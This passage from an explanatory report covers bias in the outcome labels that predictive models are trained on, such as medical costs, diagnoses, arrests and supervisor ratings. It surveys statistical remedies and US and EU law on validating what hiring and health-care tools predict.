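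The main weakness is that the indicators may share an error, just as raters may share a prejudice. Costs, diagnoses and hospital visits all depend on access to care, so the model may count access as part of health and score people who cannot reach a doctor as healthy. A developer can allow for bias in one indicator by extending the model so that race affects that indicator directly. But the developer still needs some indicator they trust, because the model cannot detect a bias that all of them share.

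### Priors for what the data lack

Bayesian models can use uncertain knowledge about the proxy's error. The developer gives each unknown quantity a prior, which assigns probabilities to its plausible values, and the program combines these priors with the data.

Mikhaeil and colleagues built such a model for diabetes. Each person has a hidden severity, which depends on features such as age. The person has diabetes if the severity passes one threshold, and gets a diagnosis if it passes a second, higher one. The second threshold is higher for people without health insurance, who see doctors less and may need worse symptoms before anyone notices. The model assumes that doctors never diagnose diabetes in someone who doesn't have it.

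In this model, lacking insurance divides a person's odds of a diagnosis by a roughly constant factor. That factor cannot be determined from the diagnosis records alone, because a low diagnosis rate among uninsured people could also mean that fewer of them have diabetes. The researchers therefore used public health research on how common the disease really is.

If such research put the factor between 1.5 and 2 (invented figures), an uninsured patient with a 20% chance of a diagnosis would have a true risk of 27% to 33%. Better research on the factor would narrow this range, whereas a million more diagnosis records would only make the 20% estimate more precise.

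Mikhaeil and colleagues also modelled arrests as a proxy for offending. Their model needs strong priors on how the features relate to offending, how offending leads to arrests and how much offending varies between people, but weak priors are enough for the other quantities. A developer who cannot justify strong priors can use the model for a sensitivity analysis instead.

*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet et al., 2025) lets developers write their assumptions about bias as short logical rules. One example amounts to "an applicant who can repay gets a loan, unless there is bias against them", with a 10% chance of bias for people from poor neighbourhoods. A neural network predicts whether each applicant can repay. The rules convert this into a predicted chance of getting a loan, which training compares with the recorded loan decisions. If the network gives an applicant from a poor neighbourhood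 a 100% chance of being able to repay, the rules give a 90% chance of a loan. After training, the developer discards the rules and uses the network alone.

For label bias, these rules contain the same information as r₀ and r₁ for each group, but people who are not statisticians can read and challenge them, and a developer can add rules for errors in the features. In their experiments, the researchers gave the method known or estimated error rates, and it outperformed standard fairness techniques. They exclude the case where the program has to learn the error rates and the network together, because many solutions then fit equally well and some of them are biased.

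### Leaving out features

A less ambitious remedy is to withhold features that would help the model learn the proxy's error. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues worked out when this improves predictions of the true outcome.

Their main example is a model that predicts rearrest. Suppose two people each have three past arrests. One lives where half of all offences lead to an arrest, and the other where a quarter do. The first person has probably committed about six offences and the second about twelve. If past offending predicts future offending and neighbourhood has little effect of its own, the first person is less likely to offend again. But that person may be more likely to be rearrested, because a larger share of offences in their area lead to arrest. A model trained to predict arrests, with neighbourhood as an input, can therefore rank the two in the wrong order.

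The theorem compares a model that uses features X with one that also uses an extra feature Z, when both predict the proxy as well as possible. Adding Z changes the mean squared error for the true outcome by

V − 2C

V is how much the larger model's predictions vary among people with the same X. C is the average covariance between those predictions and the true outcome, again among people with the same X. If C is zero or negative, adding Z can only make predictions of the true outcome worse. If Z is a single feature that enters the model linearly, this happens when Z correlates with the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions among people with the same X.

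The formula also implies that a feature can make a model worse even if it shifts predictions in the right direction. Suppose that, among people with the same record, a model that knows the neighbourhood predicts a 40% chance of rearrest in heavily policed areas and 20% elsewhere. Half the people live in each kind of area, so a model without the neighbourhood predicts 30% for everyone. The table uses invented rates of reoffending.

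| True rate, heavily policed areas | True rate, other areas | Error without neighbourhood | Error with neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 32% | 2 points | 12 points |
| 35% | 25% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 38% | 22% | 8 points | 2 points |

The models with and without neighbourhood do equally well when the true gap is half the gap in predicted arrests. If the true gap is smaller, the model without neighbourhood does better.

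Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compared two models using data on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The first used age and number of past arrests, and the second also used whether the latest arrest happened in a heavily policed district. Real reoffending is unknown, so the researchers simulated it under different assumptions about how it varies with location. The model without location was better if people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and record, while the model with location was better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The arrest data cannot show which is true, so the decision to leave out location depends on a judgement about crime and policing.

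The health-care test used the synthetic copy of the 2019 audit data but did not need simulated outcomes. Both models predicted future costs. The larger one used 150 features, including past costs and demographics, and the smaller one used only the 128 that described current health. The researchers counted how many of the patients each model ranked highest had at least three chronic conditions the following year. At every programme size they tested, the smaller model found more of these patients and also selected more Black patients. A hospital could therefore make a cost-trained model better at finding ill patients by removing the other 22 features.

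The test somewhat favours the smaller model, because features that describe current illness predict a count of illnesses. A hospital that has those counts can train on them directly, so the result matters more for developers whose only label is cost.

Leaving out a feature also discards any information it contains about the true outcome. Mikhaeil and colleagues show that where omission helps, modelling the measurement process can work even better, provided the developer knows enough about that process. Such a model can, for example, use the neighbourhood to estimate how much offending an arrest record reflects.

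If the label is sound, omitting group membership may only make the model less accurate. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company, found that loan prices differed between groups of equally creditworthy borrowers. Risk estimates that used race and gender would have eliminated these disparities. They would also have lowered approval rates by 3 percentage points for Black borrowers and raised them by 1.5 points for women, so a more accurate model does not necessarily favour a disadvantaged group.

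### Correcting with a validation subset

A validation subset of even a few hundred people is much more informative than an assumption. Adriaensen and colleagues suggest using one to estimate the error rates, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues to decide which features to leave out.

Estimating the error rates can take more data than one might expect, because only true positives provide information about r₁. Suppose that r₁ is a third in group B and that r₀ is zero. A patient with a recorded risk of 20% then has a true risk of 30%, and the table shows the range for this patient.

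| True positives checked in group B | 95% margin for r₁ | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% to 43% | 26% to 35% |
| 400 | 29% to 38% | 28% to 32% |

To find 400 people in group B who have the disease, a developer must test about 1,300 members chosen at random if 30% of the group has it, and about 13,000 if only 3% does. The developer must repeat this for every other group, and for every clinic or age band in which the error rate might differ.

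Correcting a group's average takes fewer tests because the proxy labels already provide some of the information needed. Suppose again that 20% of group B have a diagnosis and all the diagnoses are correct. The hospital then needs to test only people without a diagnosis. If it tests 400 of them at random and finds the disease in 50, or 12.5%, the estimated true rate for the group is 20% + 80% × 12.5% = 30%, with a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. Testing 400 people from the whole group and ignoring the diagnoses would give a margin of about 4.5 points, and reducing that to 2.6 would take about 1,200 tests.

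To correct individual predictions, the developer can fit a small second model on the validation subset. Its label is the reference measure, and its only features are the first model's score and the person's group. The second model estimates how much to raise or lower the scores in each group. It has only three or four coefficients, so it needs far fewer cases than a new model would. But it cannot correct the ranking of people within a group. If the first model ranks patients by how often they see a doctor, the second will adjust the scores but leave the patients in each group in the same order. Adding a feature such as the number of past visits to the second model would help, but would require more tests.

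These corrections fail if the tested subset is unrepresentative. People who agree to a free blood test may be healthier than those who refuse, or more worried about their health, and that difference will bias every corrected prediction. Corrections also go out of date. If a new clinic opens in group B's neighbourhood and doctors there start finding most of the cases they used to miss, a formula that still assumes r₁ = 1/3 will overestimate every risk in group B. The hospital therefore has to test a small random sample each year.

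## What the law asks of an outcome measure

Employers and hospitals that check or correct a biased label mostly do so by choice, because anti-discrimination law usually covers the decisions a model leads to or the features it uses, rather than the outcome it predicts. The main exception is American employment law, which since the 1970s has required employers to defend selection tests with evidence about job performance.

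### Supervisor rankings at a paper mill

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. In 1971 the US Supreme Court held that the ban also covers a test that excludes one group much more than another, whatever the employer intended, unless the employer shows that the test relates to the job. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination "disparate impact".

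In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide what counts as showing that an employment test is related to the job. A North Carolina mill had reserved its skilled jobs for white workers until 1964. After that, Black workers could move into those jobs if they passed two general ability tests, but few did. Four months before the trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the plant and designed a validation study for plant officials to carry out. Two supervisors ranked each employee against their coworkers, and the psychologist checked whether the rankings matched the test scores. The rankings had a statistically significant correlation with one test in three of ten job groups, and with at least one version of the other test in seven.

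The Court rejected the study for several reasons. Nobody had analysed what skills the jobs needed. Most of the jobs were near the top of the promotion ladder, while the tests screened applicants for jobs at the bottom. Of the 105 employees, 101 were white, and all had experience that new applicants lacked.

The Court also objected to the rankings themselves. Supervisors had to decide which of two employees "did a better job", even if the two held different jobs. The Court called this standard "fatally open to divergent interpretations", because nobody could tell which aspects of performance the supervisors had considered, or whether they had all considered the same ones.

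The Court objected to vagueness rather than prejudice. It did not find that supervisors had underrated Black employees, and a study that included only four could hardly have shown it. Clearer instructions would have largely met the objection, but supervisors who apply a clear standard consistently can still share a bias.

### Bias in the criterion

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which require employers to validate any test that has an adverse impact on a group. Adverse impact usually means that the group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

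The Guidelines go further than the Court did on bias. Under their section *Technical standards for validity studies* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2000), employers should consider possible bias when choosing and applying a criterion. They should write instructions to raters carefully and examine every criterion for anything that would unfairly alter one group's scores. They must also keep test scores from influencing the ratings later used to validate the test.

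But the section gives no method for finding bias in a criterion and no limit on how much bias is acceptable. It is much more precise about the link between test and criterion, which generally has to be statistically significant at the 5% level. It also uses the criterion to judge fairness, so a test may be unfair if one group scores lower without a matching difference in measured job performance.

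A worthless test can pass if the ratings are biased against the same group as the test. Suppose an employer's staff is split evenly between groups A and B, which perform equally well, and a test has nothing to do with performance. Both the test scores and the supervisors' ratings average one standard deviation lower for group B. Within each group, scores and ratings are unrelated, but across the whole staff they correlate at 0.20 because members of B tend to be low on both. A study of 200 employees would have about an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant correlation.

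The fairness check would not reveal the problem, because the gap in scores matches the gap in ratings. Among employees with the same score, members of B would have ratings one standard deviation lower, so the test would even appear to favor them. Correlating scores with ratings separately in each group would reveal the flaw in this particular test, but not in one that also predicts performance slightly.

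Objective criteria can also carry bias. Employers can use production rates, error rates, lateness, absence and length of service without a full job analysis if they show that these matter for the job. But in the French grocery shops, biased managers affected both absence and scanning speed.

The Guidelines also exempt most small employers from fairness studies, which compare how a test works for different groups and need large samples. An employer with 20 people in a job will probably never have to run one.

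### The federal retreat from disparate impact

An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to stop prioritizing disparate-impact cases. The order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the disparate-impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). An employer that trained a model on biased ratings without intending to discriminate therefore has much less reason to expect a federal investigation.

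The Justice Department went further on 9 June 2026, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The opinion argues that liability for unequal results alone pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, where white candidates had done better on a firefighters' promotion exam. The city faced possible liability if it used the results, and discriminated by race if it discarded them. The office concludes that liability should apply only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

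On this reading, tests are presumptively job-related, and an employer needs only a rational business purpose for using one. The employer doesn't need a validation study, so the question of whether the criterion was biased may never come up. The office objects in particular to the Guidelines' paperwork, which includes 34 "essential" items for a study that compares a test with a criterion. One of these is a full description of each criterion and of how the employer observed, recorded and evaluated it. Without that description, an outsider would find it hard to question the criterion.

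Plaintiffs could still challenge the choice of label by proposing an alternative, such as a model trained on a better measure of performance. They would have to prove that it has less disparate impact and works equally well for the employer. But models tend to do best on the outcome they were trained to predict, as the experiments with healthcare costs showed. If a court judges the two models by the employer's own ratings, the model trained on those ratings will probably score higher, even if the ratings are biased.

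The Guidelines were still in effect when the office issued its opinion, but the EEOC plans to rescind its version. The National Law Review reports that the agency projected a final rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and that the change would not affect other agencies' versions. The Labor Department's version was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-June 2026. The EEOC's proposal later went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, and the agency had apparently not published a final rule by early December.

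Zheliabovskii (2026) explains in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that the opinion does not change Title VII or end workers' right to sue over disparate impact, which Congress wrote into the statute in 1991. The law firm Littler adds that such claims also remain available under state law. Since October 2025, California's regulations have explicitly applied the state's ban on disparate impact to automated hiring systems, and an Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Neither state prescribes how to check the outcome a model predicts.

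*Albemarle* also remains a precedent, though it would be a weaker one if the Guidelines disappeared. The Court judged the mill's study by an earlier set of EEOC guidelines, which it said deserved "great deference". Courts no longer defer to agencies in this way, so a plaintiff would have to rely more on the Court's own reasoning and on psychologists' professional standards.

### Which corrections an employer may use

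American law also limits the remedies. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex. Booth and colleagues interpret the Act to mean that a hiring model cannot use group membership even to correct for its poorer performance on people with darker skin. This is a serious obstacle to several statistical corrections, including the error-rate formula, which raises scores by different amounts for different groups.

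Training on a better label avoids that problem, since everyone with the same features still gets the same score. But the employer's reason for changing the label could matter. The Office of Legal Counsel treats even a neutral rule as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. By that standard, an employer that replaces vague ratings with work samples because they measure job performance better has a stronger legal defense than one that tries ten labels and keeps whichever selects the most balanced group.

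### Decision tools in American health care

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule under that section covers "patient care decision support tools", meaning any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions. Hospitals and other covered organisations must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. Both duties have applied since 1 May 2025.

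The rule's duty to search covers a tool's inputs but not the outcome it predicts. Impact Pro, the algorithm that ranked patients by predicted cost, did not use race, but it did use age and sex. If enrolling patients in a care programme counts as a clinical decision, a hospital would have to identify the tool because of those two inputs and then reduce the risk of discrimination from its use. Removing age and sex would take the tool outside this duty without changing the cost label, though the rule's general ban on discriminating through decision tools would still apply.

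A federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025 but left these duties in place. They are hard to enforce against a biased label because Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, and the Supreme Court held in 2001 that private plaintiffs can't sue under Title VI for disparate impact. They have to prove that the developer intended to discriminate, and a developer who chose cost because it was convenient probably didn't. In December 2025 the Justice Department also removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations.

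### The European duty to examine data

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating the label. Article 10 applies to the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems, which include most tools for selecting job applicants. Developers must examine these data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take appropriate measures against any they find. They must also state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent".

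On a natural reading, that last duty covers the choice of label. A developer who trains on spending would have to write down that they are using it to represent medical need, and a regulator could ask for evidence that it does. Article 10 also covers how people annotate and label the data, which would include interviewers' ratings. Under strict conditions, it allows developers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity if they need it to detect and correct bias.

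The law does not require a reference measure or a validation subset, and it sets no limit on label bias. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* criticises recent regulation for leaving developers to guess how much effort is sufficient. The researchers also think that policy puts too much weight on whether data are representative, since label bias did more damage than underrepresentation in their experiments.

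The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties in Article 10. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### Counting selections or questioning the label

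New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex and racial group, and for combinations of the two, then divides each rate by the highest group's rate. For tools that produce scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio, and the auditor does not have to examine what the tool predicts.

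The law does not cover hospitals, but applying the same arithmetic to the health-cost algorithm shows how much depends on the kind of audit.

| Audit | Comparison between Black and white patients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | Share above the 97th percentile of scores | White patients' rate is 0.63 times Black patients' |
| Calibration for cost | Later spending at the median score | $5,147 and $4,995 |
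| Label | Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 and 3.8 |

Black patients were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to score above the threshold, so an auditor applying the four-fifths rule to selection rates would have concluded that the algorithm disadvantaged white patients, when it actually disadvantaged Black patients. An auditor checking calibration would have found almost nothing wrong. Only the label audit would have revealed the bias.

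Comparing selection rates would have exposed the biased label in the invented hospital. The model selected 30% of group A and 10% of group B, a ratio of 0.33, and because the groups were equally ill, the gap came from the label. But an auditor who has only the selection rates does not know whether the groups are equally ill.

The same problem arises in hiring. In the 2024 experiment with real job applicants, selecting the top quarter by the AI tool's scores would have given men 0.64 times the women's selection rate. Selecting by the recruiters' scores would have given women about 0.85 times the men's rate. An employer that wanted good audit figures would choose the recruiters' scores, even though the tool's scores better predicted who found a new job.
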